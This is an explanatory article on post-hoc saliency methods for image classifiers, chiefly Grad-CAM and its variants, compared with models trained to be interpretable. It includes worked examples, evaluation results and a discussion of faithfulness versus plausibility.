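# Grad-CAM and Other Post-hoc Saliency Methods Compared with Training Image Models to Be Interpretable

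## Two ways to make an image classifier explain itself

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as bird species or grades of arthritis. Most modern classifiers are deep neural networks, which are accurate but give no reasons for their answers. Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, attribute this difficulty to the use of learned features. In older systems, experts designed the features, such as edge detectors and colour histograms, so a person could trace a decision back to them. A deep network learns its own unnamed features from the training images.

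Researchers have two ways of finding out what an image classifier relies on. They can leave the trained network as it is and compute a saliency map, a heatmap over the image that scores how much each region or pixel mattered to the output. Grad-CAM is among the most widely used methods for doing this. Or they can change the network's architecture or its training loss (the quantity that training minimizes) so that people can read the network's own computation as an explanation.

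### From pixels to class scores

ResNet-50, for example, is a convolutional network that He, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015). Its input is a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, about 150,000 numbers in all. The first layer has 64 filters, each a block of weights covering 7 by 7 pixels in three colours. Each filter moves across the image two pixels at a time. At every position, the layer multiplies the weights by the pixel values under them and adds up the products. Each filter produces a grid of 112 by 112 activations, called a feature map, with high values where the image resembles the pattern in the filter's weights.

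Later layers do the same to the feature maps of the layer before. The grid shrinks as the number of maps grows, from 256 maps of 56 by 56 to 512 of 28 by 28, 1,024 of 14 by 14, and finally 2,048 of 7 by 7. Each cell of the last grid corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels, although a much wider area of the image affects its value. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, describe a feature map at this depth as a map of where some visual pattern is present. Someone still has to find out which pattern it is, and *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced a technique for showing what input activates a given feature map. According to Aysel and colleagues, early studies of this sort found that the patterns a network detects, called its learned features, were edges and lines in the first layers, textures further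 on, and parts of objects near the end.

All of this is the backbone, the part of the network that turns pixels into features. The rest of ResNet-50 is a small classifier. It averages each of the 2,048 maps over its 49 cells, then computes a logit for each of 1,000 classes as a weighted sum of those averages. Finally, the softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their total.

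Explanations usually start from the logit rather than the probability, because a class's probability can rise when only the other classes' logits have changed. For example, if a classifier with two classes gives a picture a logit of 5 for "cat" and 3 for "dog", the probability of "cat" is 0.88. If the dog logit falls to 1, the probability of "cat" rises to 0.98, even though the cat logit is still 5. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman gave this reason for using logits in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), which brought gradient-based saliency maps to convolutional networks.

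Their method begins with a simple case. If the logit were just a weighted sum of pixel values, the size of each weight would tell how much its pixel mattered. A deep network is far from linear, but close to one particular image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it:

$$S_c(I) \approx w^{\top} I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Here $S_c$ is the logit of class $c$, and $w$ is its gradient with respect to the image, a list with one entry for every colour value of every pixel. An entry of 0.02 means that raising that value by a small amount raises the logit by about 0.02 times as much. Backpropagation, which also computes the gradients used to adjust the weights during training, computes the whole list in a single backward pass while the weights stay fixed. For the heatmap, Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value among each pixel's three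 entries.

This kind of gradient measures how sensitive the logit is to small changes in a pixel, which is not quite the same as the effect of painting over the pixel. The backward pass can also stop at the feature maps and give the gradient of the logit with respect to each of their cells. Grad-CAM uses those gradients.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, the other main kind of image network. It cuts the image into square patches, typically 16 pixels on a side, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a 14-by-14 grid of 196 patches. The network turns each patch into a vector, adds a code for its position, and puts one extra vector, the class token, at the front. In every layer, self-attention updates each vector with a weighted mixture of all the vectors, using weights computed afresh for each image. The class token's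 final state goes to the classifier. Self-attention can link opposite corners of the picture in the first layer, whereas a convolutional layer can only combine neighbouring cells. A patch's vector deep in the network may therefore hold information from anywhere in the image, which makes it harder to trace the vector back to a particular place. Heatmaps for these models are often made up of whole patches.

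### Explaining a finished model, or training a readable one

A post-hoc method explains a trained model without changing it, by showing where in an image the evidence for the model's output lies. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) emphasize that their method works without retraining on a wide range of convolutional networks, including ones that write captions or answer questions about pictures. This is useful because the person who needs the explanation is often not the person who trained the model. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, says that post-hoc methods dominate in clinics because black-box models are prevalent among deployed tools.

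The other approach starts from a different question: "can the model be made to compute with parts we can read?" A model is interpretable by design if its builders chose its loss or architecture so that its own computation can serve as the explanation. (Some authors write "ante-hoc", "intrinsic" or "inherently interpretable".) What counts as a readable part varies a good deal:

- In a concept bottleneck model the parts are named concepts. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained a network to score ten clinical findings in a knee X-ray, bone spurs and narrowed joint space among them, and to predict the severity of arthritis from those ten scores alone.
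- In a prototype network they are remembered examples. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built a bird classifier, ProtoPNet, that compares patches of a new photograph with learned prototypes, each tied to a patch of a training image. One sparrow's head scored 3.954 for similarity to a clay-colored sparrow's head and another prototype, a Brewer's sparrow's head, scored only 1.447. The logits are weighted sums of such scores.
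- In a B-cos network they are the pixels themselves. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, replaced the basic operation in every layer with one that responds strongly only when input and weights point the same way. The output is then an exact sum of pixel contributions.

A milder intervention, explanation regularization, can keep the architecture and add a term to the training loss that rewards explanations with some chosen property.

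The argument for training a model to be interpretable is that a post-hoc explanation is produced separately, after training, and may misrepresent how the model works. Chen and colleagues argue that saliency maps do not explain how a network reaches its decisions, while ProtoPNet uses its similarity scores to classify. Koh and colleagues add that a post-hoc search for a concept fails if the network never learned it. The argument is sound, but it does not show that people understand the model's parts correctly. A score labelled "bone spur" may measure something else, even if the network uses it to classify. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which is about language models, Jacovi and Goldberg warn that inherent interpretability is only a claim until someone has tested it, and that it should face the same tests as post-hoc methods. Their example is attention, which researchers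 first took for a built-in explanation and later came to doubt.

The two approaches are not perfectly distinct. Reviews classify class activation mapping (CAM) as a post-hoc method, but it requires a network that averages its feature maps just before the final layer, so Zhou and colleagues had to rebuild and retrain existing networks to use it. Böhle and colleagues obtain their explanations with a backward pass, much as a saliency method does, but they designed and trained the network to be explainable by that pass.

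The post-hoc methods are older. Gradient maps date from December 2013, CAM from a December 2015 preprint published at a conference in 2016, and Grad-CAM from October 2016. Among models trained to be interpretable, ProtoPNet appeared as a preprint in 2018 and in its final form in 2019. Concept bottlenecks followed in 2020, reviving an idea tried in 2009 that ordinary deep networks had since overtaken in accuracy. B-cos networks came in 2022.

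### Faithfulness, localization and plausibility

People judge explanations by at least three standards, and the literature has not always kept them apart.

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model's output depends on. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a faithful heatmap should identify every region that substantially influences the output, and no others. Faithfulness has to be a matter of degree because, as Selvaraju and colleagues point out, the only fully faithful explanation might be a complete description of the network, which nobody could read.

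Localization is how well a saliency map overlaps the object or region people have marked, such as a box around a dog or a radiologist's outline of a lesion. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) describes two common measures. The Pointing Game checks whether the map's highest-scoring pixel falls inside the marked region, and Relevance Mass Accuracy is the fraction of the map's total relevance that falls inside it. Neither measures whether the model's output depends on that region.

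Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg insist that human judgement can measure only plausibility, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

An invented case shows how faithfulness and plausibility can differ. A hospital group trains a classifier to tell malignant tumours from benign ones. Its cancer centre, where most of the tumours are malignant, places a metal tag beside the patient during a scan, and its other clinics do not. The network comes to depend on the tag. A heatmap that highlights the tag is faithful, but it fails the Pointing Game because the radiologist outlined the tumour, and a doctor may well conclude that the heatmap is broken. A heatmap that highlights the tumour would pass the Pointing Game and satisfy the doctor, but it would be unfaithful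 because the classifier relies on the tag. The radiology review describes this second case as more worrying, since nobody can distinguish it by eye from an explanation that is both plausible and faithful.

The early saliency papers still relied on localization. Simonyan and colleagues reasoned that the pixels with the largest gradients should correspond to the object's location, and entered their maps in an object-localization contest. Selvaraju and colleagues considered localizing the target class part of a good visual explanation, though they tested faithfulness separately. Assuming that the classifier depends on the object is harmless if it does, but whether it does is usually what one wants to find out.

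The tag in the example is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the task. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects many cases, including networks that recognize cows on grass but fail on cows at the beach. Ordinary test scores do not reveal shortcuts, because test images usually come from the same source as the training images and contain the same cue.

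Hospital tags are also a problem in practice. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues pooled chest X-rays from two hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from one system and 1.2% from the other. They scored classifiers by AUC, the chance that a random positive case ranks above a random negative one. Ranking the X-rays by hospital system alone, without looking at them, gave 0.861. A network trained on the pooled data reached 0.931 on new images from the same pool, but only 0.805 and 0.733 within the individual systems, and 0.815 at a third. Much of its pooled score evidently came from telling the hospitals apart.

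Heatmaps in the same study highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the X-ray. Geirhos and colleagues describe this as a pneumonia classifier learning to detect the token. The evidence for that is a little less direct, because the heatmaps came from a separate network that Zech and colleagues had trained to identify the hospital. That network did not need the token, since on average about 36 of the 49 cells in its final grid were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. A faithful map of such a model would cover most of the image, and a viewer might mistake it for noise.

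Even a faithful saliency map may not reveal a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned the positions and ignored the shapes. A heatmap for one of these pictures could correctly highlight the star, but it would look the same if the network had relied on shape. Nguyen, Pham and Vo (2025), in *xAI-CV*, count this among the general limits of saliency maps, which do not show whether a highlighted region mattered, for example, as a bird's beak or merely as a bright area.

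## Computing a Grad-CAM map

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) produces a heatmap for one image, one class and one convolutional layer. It weights each feature map by how strongly its pattern raises the class's logit, then adds up the weighted maps to show where the evidence for the class lies.

### From gradients to a heatmap

The user first chooses a class, which need not be the one the network predicted. For a photograph of a boxer dog beside a cat, the maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" should highlight different animals. Grad-CAM normally starts from the logit of the chosen class, but Selvaraju and colleagues point out that it can start from any differentiable output, including the words of a caption.

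The user also chooses a layer, usually the last convolutional one, because its features tend to correspond to parts of objects and its activations still have positions on a grid. Later layers may lose those positions, as in many older networks where the next layers are fully connected, meaning every output has its own weight for every input.

A forward pass gives the feature maps of the chosen layer, $A^1$ to $A^K$, each with $Z$ cells. A backward pass from the logit $S_c$ then gives a gradient for every cell, which measures how fast the logit rises as the activation in row $i$ and column $j$ of map $k$ rises. Grad-CAM averages these gradients over all the cells of a map:

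$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i \sum_j \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

The result is a single weight for the whole map. More of pattern $k$ tends to raise the logit if the weight is positive and lower it if the weight is negative. Like a pixel's gradient, the weight describes only small changes. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, warn that if the network's response has levelled off, the gradient can be weak even for a pattern that mattered.

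The next step multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps cell by cell, and replaces negative totals with zero (an operation called ReLU):

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative cells because they want to show what supports the class, and negative cells probably belong to other objects. They tested this choice on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by drawing a box around the hottest region of each map and measuring localization error, the percentage of images for which either the predicted class or the box was wrong. Keeping the negative cells by leaving out the ReLU raised the error from 59.65% to 74.98%. Using the largest gradient in each map instead of the average raised it much less, from 59.65% to 59.96%.

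A user can see the discarded evidence by flipping the sign of the gradients and repeating the calculation. The new map highlights regions that count against the class, so removing their contents should raise the logit.

The map has only as many cells as the layer's grid, so software enlarges it to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring cells smoothly. The software also rescales the values to run from 0 to 1. This gives the strongest cell a value of 1 however weak the evidence was, so a bright map does not imply a high score. Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that the VGG-16 network gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer" fell to about $10^{-20}$, yet the Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still picked out the dog. They present this as robustness, but it is also a reason to read the class's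 score alongside its map.

### A worked example

Suppose a layer has two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells, and the chosen class is "cat". Map 1 responds to whiskers and has an activation of 4 at the top left. Map 2 responds to floppy ears and has an activation of 2 at the bottom right. All other activations are zero.

$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

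The gradient of the cat logit is 0.5 in every cell of map 1 and −0.25 in every cell of map 2. The averages are the same numbers, so the weights are 0.5 and −0.25, and the calculation runs as follows:

$$0.5\,A^1-0.25\,A^2=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&-0.5\end{pmatrix}\;\xrightarrow{\ \mathrm{ReLU}\ }\;\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

After enlargement, the heatmap is bright at the top left and fades towards the other corners. The floppy ear does not appear, although it lowered the logit. If the signs of the gradients were flipped, the map would be 0.5 at the bottom right and zero elsewhere.

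### Class activation mapping as a special case

Grad-CAM generalizes CAM, the earlier method of Zhou and colleagues, which needs a network that averages each feature map just before the final layer, a step known as global average pooling. If $w_k^c$ is the weight that connects map $k$ to class $c$, and we ignore any constant term, the logit is

$$S_c=\sum_k w_k^c\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}^k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\underbrace{\sum_k w_k^c A_{ij}^k}_{M^c_{ij}}$$

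The second form only reorders the sums. Here $M^c_{ij}$ is the CAM value for cell $(i,j)$, and the logit is the average of these values over the grid, so the map breaks the logit down exactly by position.

Differentiating the logit with respect to any activation in map $k$ gives $w_k^c/Z$. This gradient is the same in every cell, so averaging over the map gives $\alpha_k^c=w_k^c/Z$. Grad-CAM's weighted sum is therefore the CAM map divided by $Z$, a constant that disappears when the software rescales the map. The only remaining difference is that Grad-CAM applies a ReLU to the sum.

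When Zhou and colleagues rebuilt networks for CAM, classification error rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGG and from 31.9% to 35.0% for GoogLeNet. Grad-CAM needs only gradients, so it works on the original network and avoids this loss of accuracy. The advantage matters less for newer networks such as ResNet-50, which already use global average pooling. For these networks, Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer keeps CAM's exact relation to the logit, apart from the negative values it drops.

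### Where averaging goes wrong

In other networks, the gradient can differ from cell to cell. A fully connected layer has a separate weight for each position, so a pattern may affect the score at the top of the image but not at the bottom, and Grad-CAM loses this difference when it averages the gradient over all cells.

In this example, a single 2×2 feature map has an activation of 3 at the top right and zeros elsewhere. The gradient is 0.8 at the top left and zero in the other three cells.

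$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&3\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A}=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The average gradient is 0.8 / 4 = 0.2, so Grad-CAM gives the top right cell a value of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. But the gradient in that cell is zero, so a small change in its activation would not affect the logit. The network would respond to the pattern if it appeared at the top left, but it does not appear there.

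Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this flaw and proposed a repair. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by the gradient in its own cell and only then adds up the maps:

$$H^c_{ij}=\sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}\,A_{ij}^k$$

In the example, the top right cell gets 0 × 3 = 0 and the top left gets 0.8 × 0 = 0, so the map is blank.

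Grad-CAM and HiResCAM agree whenever the gradient is constant across each feature map, as in the cat example above. Global average pooling guarantees this at the last convolutional layer. The methods can differ in a network that feeds its last feature maps, cell by cell, into a single fully connected layer. Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM is exact in this case, because the gradients are the layer's weights and the products are the terms that the network adds up to get the logit. With several fully connected layers, as in VGG-16, neither method is guaranteed to be exact.

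Crowd workers compared Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps from a ResNet-34 trained without global average pooling, for 250 pairs of image and class. For most classes, they more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be larger, smoother and more focused on the object. For dogs, they picked the Grad-CAM map as larger in 71% of answers and the HiResCAM map in 14%. Grad-CAM also overlapped better with hand-drawn outlines of the objects, scoring 31.8 against 29.1, where 100 is a perfect match. On a DenseNet-121 also trained without global average pooling, the gap was only half a point. HiResCAM is provably more faithful in these networks, so a person choosing the more plausible-looking map would probably have picked the less faithful one.

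### Highlighting what the model cannot use

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested for this kind of error with a network that cannot use part of its input. They took a variant of VGG-16 whose last convolutional layer produces maps of 14 by 14 cells. Between that layer and the first fully connected layer, they fixed at zero every weight attached to the lower nine rows, so only the upper five rows can affect the output. Each cell draws on a wide area of the image, so those five rows also depend on pixels some way further down, but not on the bottom 54 of the 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the image. The network still reaches 66.5% accuracy on ImageNet, against 71.5% for the same network without this restriction.

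They made test images by stacking two animals of the same class, with the lower one mostly or wholly in the ignored strip. One set of 100 images joined pairs of photographs, and another 100 came from an image generator. They then divided the heatmap's strength inside the strip by its strength over the whole image, measuring each as the square root of the summed squares. For Grad-CAM, this ratio averaged 22.7% on the joined photographs and 21.6% on the generated images. Six related methods averaged between about 19% and 56%, while HiResCAM scored zero on both sets.

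This follows from the formula. A filter that responds to fur responds to both animals. If fur in the upper part of the picture raises the logit, the whole feature map gets a positive weight, and Grad-CAM applies that weight to the lower animal's fur as well.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved a theorem about a small network with random weights and a similar block. If the network has more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value is positive even in the ignored half, wherever the image is not black. This is weaker evidence than the trained network, because with random weights the sum in any cell is as likely to be negative as positive, and the ReLU keeps only the positive cases.

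HiResCAM gets a perfect score but makes the opposite error. Its map is zero in all nine blocked rows, so the lowest 61% of the image is blank once the map is enlarged. The network ignores only 24% of the image, so HiResCAM leaves blank a band covering 37% of the image that can affect the output. Laying a coarse grid over an image treats each cell as if it depended only on the pixels directly beneath it, but in every deep convolutional network the cells also depend on surrounding pixels. CAM on a ResNet-50 has the same problem, even though its cell values add up correctly.

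If a classifier ends in global average pooling, Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer loses nothing by averaging the gradients. If it ends in one fully connected layer, HiResCAM is the better choice and takes no more computation. If it ends in several fully connected layers, a highlighted region needs to be checked another way, such as by covering it up and running the network again.

### Choosing the layer

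For a 224-by-224-pixel image, the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 outputs a 14-by-14 grid, so each cell corresponds to a square 16 pixels wide. ResNet-50's grid is 7 by 7, so its Grad-CAM map contains 49 numbers, and the smooth contours in the displayed heatmap come from interpolating between them.

Such a coarse grid misses small and thin things. When Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps as a starting point for outlining objects, the method failed on bicycles, and they attributed this to the low resolution. Zhou and colleagues found that the grid affects localization more generally. When they rebuilt GoogLeNet so that its last grid was 14 by 14 instead of 7 by 7, localization error, counting any of the network's five best guesses, fell from 49.3% to 43.0%, even though the network became worse at classification.

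An earlier layer has a finer grid but simpler learned features. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) reports that maps from such a layer, with a grid of 56 by 56 for example, tend to be noisy and less specific to the class. Selvaraju and colleagues also found that maps were worse at earlier layers in several networks. In a 200-layer ResNet, the map changed little between adjacent layers except where the grid changed size, and in the earlier blocks it no longer located the object.

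The term "last convolutional layer" can be ambiguous. *CASE* (2025) compared two candidates near the end of DenseNet-201. At the final convolution, fewer than 20 channels were active per class on average, compared with several hundred in other networks, yet the maps for different classes were clearly distinct. The results were less consistent at a nearby normalization layer. The paper concludes that the choice of layer needs a reason beyond convention. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends that anyone publishing a Grad-CAM map report the layer and check that the map changes when the network's weights are randomized.

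Changing the method is sometimes an alternative to changing the layer. *On Thin Ice* (2025), a study of aerial wildlife monitoring, used HiResCAM and a related method, LayerCAM, for small, faint animals because neither method averages the gradient over the image. The "HiRes" in HiResCAM is short for "high-resolution", which is a little misleading because its grid at a given layer is as coarse as Grad-CAM's. HiResCAM improves only the values in the cells.

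### Guided Grad-CAM

A coarse map may show that the network used the cat without showing whether it used the stripes, the ears or the eyes. Selvaraju and colleagues tried to add this detail by combining Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation, an earlier method that carries the gradient back to the pixels and sets negative values to zero at each ReLU. Guided backpropagation gives sharp pictures, but they look nearly the same whichever class the user chooses. Guided Grad-CAM enlarges the Grad-CAM map to the size of the image and multiplies it pixel by pixel with the guided backpropagation picture. Grad-CAM selects the region for the class, and guided backpropagation supplies the texture inside it. For "tiger cat", the result shows the cat's stripes and leaves out the dog.

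The texture in a Guided Grad-CAM image is less trustworthy than the region it highlights. Draelos and Carin describe later tests in which guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM still produced convincing pictures when the network's weights were random, while Grad-CAM passed the same tests. Other researchers showed that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image, so the visible stripes may come more from the photograph than from anything the network learned about tiger cats.

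### The original evaluation

Besides running user studies, Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with other methods available in 2016, including c-MWP, which passes a class score back through the network as a set of probabilities. The table gives localization errors on ImageNet, where lower is better. It also gives correlations with occlusion maps on PASCAL VOC 2007, a smaller set of photographs, where higher is better.

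| Method | Localization error, best guess | Localization error, best five guesses | Correlation with occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 56.51% | 46.41% | 0.254 |
| CAM | 57.20% | 45.14% | 0.208 |
| c-MWP | 70.92% | 63.04% | 0.220 |
| Pixel gradients | 61.12% | 51.46% | not reported |
| Guided backpropagation | not reported | not reported | 0.168 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | not reported | not reported | 0.261 |

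Grad-CAM and CAM localized objects about equally well, with each slightly ahead on one measure. Grad-CAM's error is lower here than in the design comparisons because this test used ten crops of each image instead of one. The stronger argument for Grad-CAM at the time was that it worked on the original VGG-16, which was more accurate than the version modified for CAM.

Grad-CAM also beat c-MWP in a version of the Pointing Game, by 70.58% to 60.30%. Selvaraju and colleagues changed the rules, so these figures are not comparable with ordinary Pointing Game scores. They computed maps for the network's top five predicted classes and let each method reject a class if its map was too weak. Rejecting a class that was absent from the image counted as a hit. Which network they used is also unclear, because they list GoogLeNet in the main text of the paper's later version and VGG-16 in its appendix.

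Neither of these localization tests measures faithfulness. Draelos and Carin argue that only a proof can establish that a method is faithful to a type of model. That is a demanding standard, and their own proof covers only networks that end in a single fully connected layer.

The occlusion test comes closer to measuring faithfulness because it changes the input. Selvaraju and colleagues covered one patch of an image at a time, recorded how much the class score changed, and built a map from the results. They then computed the rank correlation between that map and each heatmap, where 1 means that the two maps put all regions in the same order and 0 means no relation. Over 2,510 images, Grad-CAM scored 0.254, which is a weak correlation but higher than any earlier method's. This supports the claim that Grad-CAM was more faithful than those methods. The later version of the paper reports a much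 higher correlation for Grad-CAM, 0.60, on a network that answers questions about pictures, against 0.42 for guided backpropagation.

Ten years on, gradient-based methods like Grad-CAM are still the reference point for most research on class activation maps, according to Eshghi and colleagues, who reviewed 57 papers on such methods. They list the coarse grid and the averaged gradient among Grad-CAM's known limitations. Papers on many of its successors report better localization or faithfulness, but often on different datasets and with different measures, so the published scores cannot be used to rank all the methods together.

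## Choosing among other saliency methods

Grad-CAM uses the feature maps near the end of a network. Other saliency methods follow the gradient all the way back to the pixels, hide parts of the image and record how the output changes, or trace how a transformer passes information between patches. They require anywhere from one pass through the network to several thousand, and they can give quite different maps for the same prediction.

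### Pixel gradients and SmoothGrad

The gradient map of Simonyan and colleagues needs only one forward and one backward pass, works on any differentiable network and gives a value for every pixel, but it often looks like scattered speckle. To find the cause, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, gradually added imperceptible noise to a photograph and tracked the gradient at a single pixel. The network classified every version correctly, but the pixel's gradient fluctuated sharply. A gradient map computed from one image may therefore not hold for other images that look identical to it.

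Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient maps of $n$ noisy copies of the image:

$$\hat M_c(I)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_c(I+\varepsilon_i),\qquad \varepsilon_i\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

Here $M_c$ is the ordinary gradient map for class $c$. Noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values gave the best-looking maps on the Inception network, and using more than 50 copies changed little, so SmoothGrad takes about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 images by eye and found the smoothed maps more coherent, but they had no measure of faithfulness. They also concede that the speckle might be real, because a network could depend on pixels scattered across the image. In that case smoothing would hide pixels the network relies on.

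Another common variant multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. In a linear model, this product is the pixel's contribution to the score. The resulting maps are sharper, though part of the sharpness comes from the photograph. A pixel with a value of zero gets zero saliency whatever its gradient, so if zero means black, the map cannot highlight a black ball on a white background.

### Saturation and Integrated Gradients

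All these methods can fail when an input contains more than enough evidence to produce the model's output. For example, the function $f(x)=\min(x,1)$ rises until $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the output is 1, and it would fall to 0 if $x$ were 0, so the output depends on $x$. But the gradient at $x=2$ is 0, so the gradient method assigns $x$ no importance. Multiplying the gradient by the input also gives 0, as does SmoothGrad unless its noise is large enough to push $x$ below 1.

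Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solved this problem with Integrated Gradients. The user picks a baseline image $x'$ that stands for the absence of any signal, usually a black one. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real image $x$ and accumulates the gradients along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

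$F$ is the model's output for the class, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the point on the path is $2\alpha$. The gradient is 1 until $\alpha=0.5$ and 0 afterwards, so the integral is 0.5, and multiplying by $(2-0)$ gives 1, which is the whole change in output. The values for all pixels always add up to $F(x)-F(x')$, a property called completeness.

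Software replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 evenly spaced points, each needing its own gradient. Sundararajan and colleagues advise checking that the pixel attributions add up to roughly the right total, and using more points if they do not.

The value assigned to $x$ depends on the baseline. If the baseline in the example is 0.5, $x$ gets 0.5, because the output rises only from 0.5 to 1. If the baseline is 1, $x$ gets 0. These results are consistent because each explains a different change in output, but a reader must know the baseline to interpret the map.

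The formula also causes a problem for images because it multiplies by $x_i-x_i'$, so any pixel that matches the baseline gets exactly zero. With a black baseline, the black ball disappears again, and so would any evidence in the fully black parts of an X-ray. A white baseline would hide white regions instead. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a class score near zero and contains no signal of its own. They note that random noise also qualifies, although black may show edges more cleanly. Comparing maps from two baselines is sensible when dark regions could matter.

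Sundararajan and colleagues argued for their method from axioms because they found that experiments could not distinguish a bad explanation from a badly behaved model. One axiom requires an input to get a nonzero value if the image and baseline differ only in that input and produce different outputs. Another requires two networks that compute the same function to get the same explanation. They also proved that, among methods that accumulate gradients along a single path, only the straight line always treats interchangeable inputs equally. This proof is less decisive than it sounds because, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, such proofs fix the type of attribution and the path in advance.

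Sundararajan and colleagues give an example where the axioms do not determine which method to choose. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, which rise from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Integrated Gradients credits the whole change in output to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the path. Shapley values, an older method from economics that averages over the orders in which the inputs could change, give each input half the credit. Both methods' credits add up to the change in output, and the paper calls the choice between them "somewhat subjective".

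Guided Backpropagation, which gives Guided Grad-CAM its sharp texture, does not solve the saturation problem. It passes nothing back through a ReLU that was switched off, so it too can give zero to an input that changed the output. Smilkov and colleagues also found that it failed on some photographs, especially those with plain backgrounds. It needs only one backward pass, but so does a plain gradient, and there is little reason to choose Guided Backpropagation for explaining a prediction.

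### Occlusion and RISE

Occlusion, the patch-covering test that Selvaraju and colleagues used to check Grad-CAM, is also a saliency method. A 64-by-64-pixel window that moves 8 pixels at a time has 441 positions in a 224-by-224 image, so the map requires 441 forward passes. The method needs no gradients and works on any model, including one available only as an online service.

Occlusion that covers one region at a time can miss evidence that appears twice. Suppose a model computes $\min(a+b,1)$ and two image regions supply $a=1$ and $b=1$. Covering either region leaves the output at 1, so occlusion gives both a score of zero, although covering both would bring the output to 0. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero would give $a$ and $b$ a score of 0.5 each. Zech and colleagues' hospital-detecting network is a realistic example of such repeated evidence, since any one of dozens of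 places in each X-ray was enough to identify the hospital.

RISE (randomized input sampling for explanation) avoids the problem by hiding many regions at once. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, made each mask by switching the cells of a 7-by-7 grid on or off at random, enlarging the grid smoothly to more than the size of the image, and cropping it at a random offset. They multiplied the image by the mask and recorded the probability of the class. The importance of a pixel $p$ is the average probability over the masks that left it visible:

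$$V(p)\approx\frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I\odot M_i)\,M_i(p)$$

$M_i$ is the $i$-th of $N$ masks, $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is the average visibility of a pixel, and $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. In the example with $a$ and $b$, the output is 1 whenever either region is visible, so both score 1. An irrelevant region scores 0.75, because the output is 1 unless the mask hides both $a$ and $b$, which happens a quarter of the time. RISE therefore picks out the right regions, but irrelevant ones do not score zero, so only differences within a map are meaningful.

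Petsiuk and colleagues ran RISE with 4,000 masks per image for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50. They compared methods by the deletion score, which is the average class probability as the highest-ranked pixels are removed (lower is better), and the insertion score, which is the average as those pixels are added (higher is better). On ImageNet with ResNet-50, RISE scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion, compared with 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM and 0.142 and 0.662 for the sliding window. RISE was also useful for examining individual mistakes, such as a photograph for which ResNet-50 predicted both "sheep" and "cow" and the map for "cow" highlighted a black sheep.

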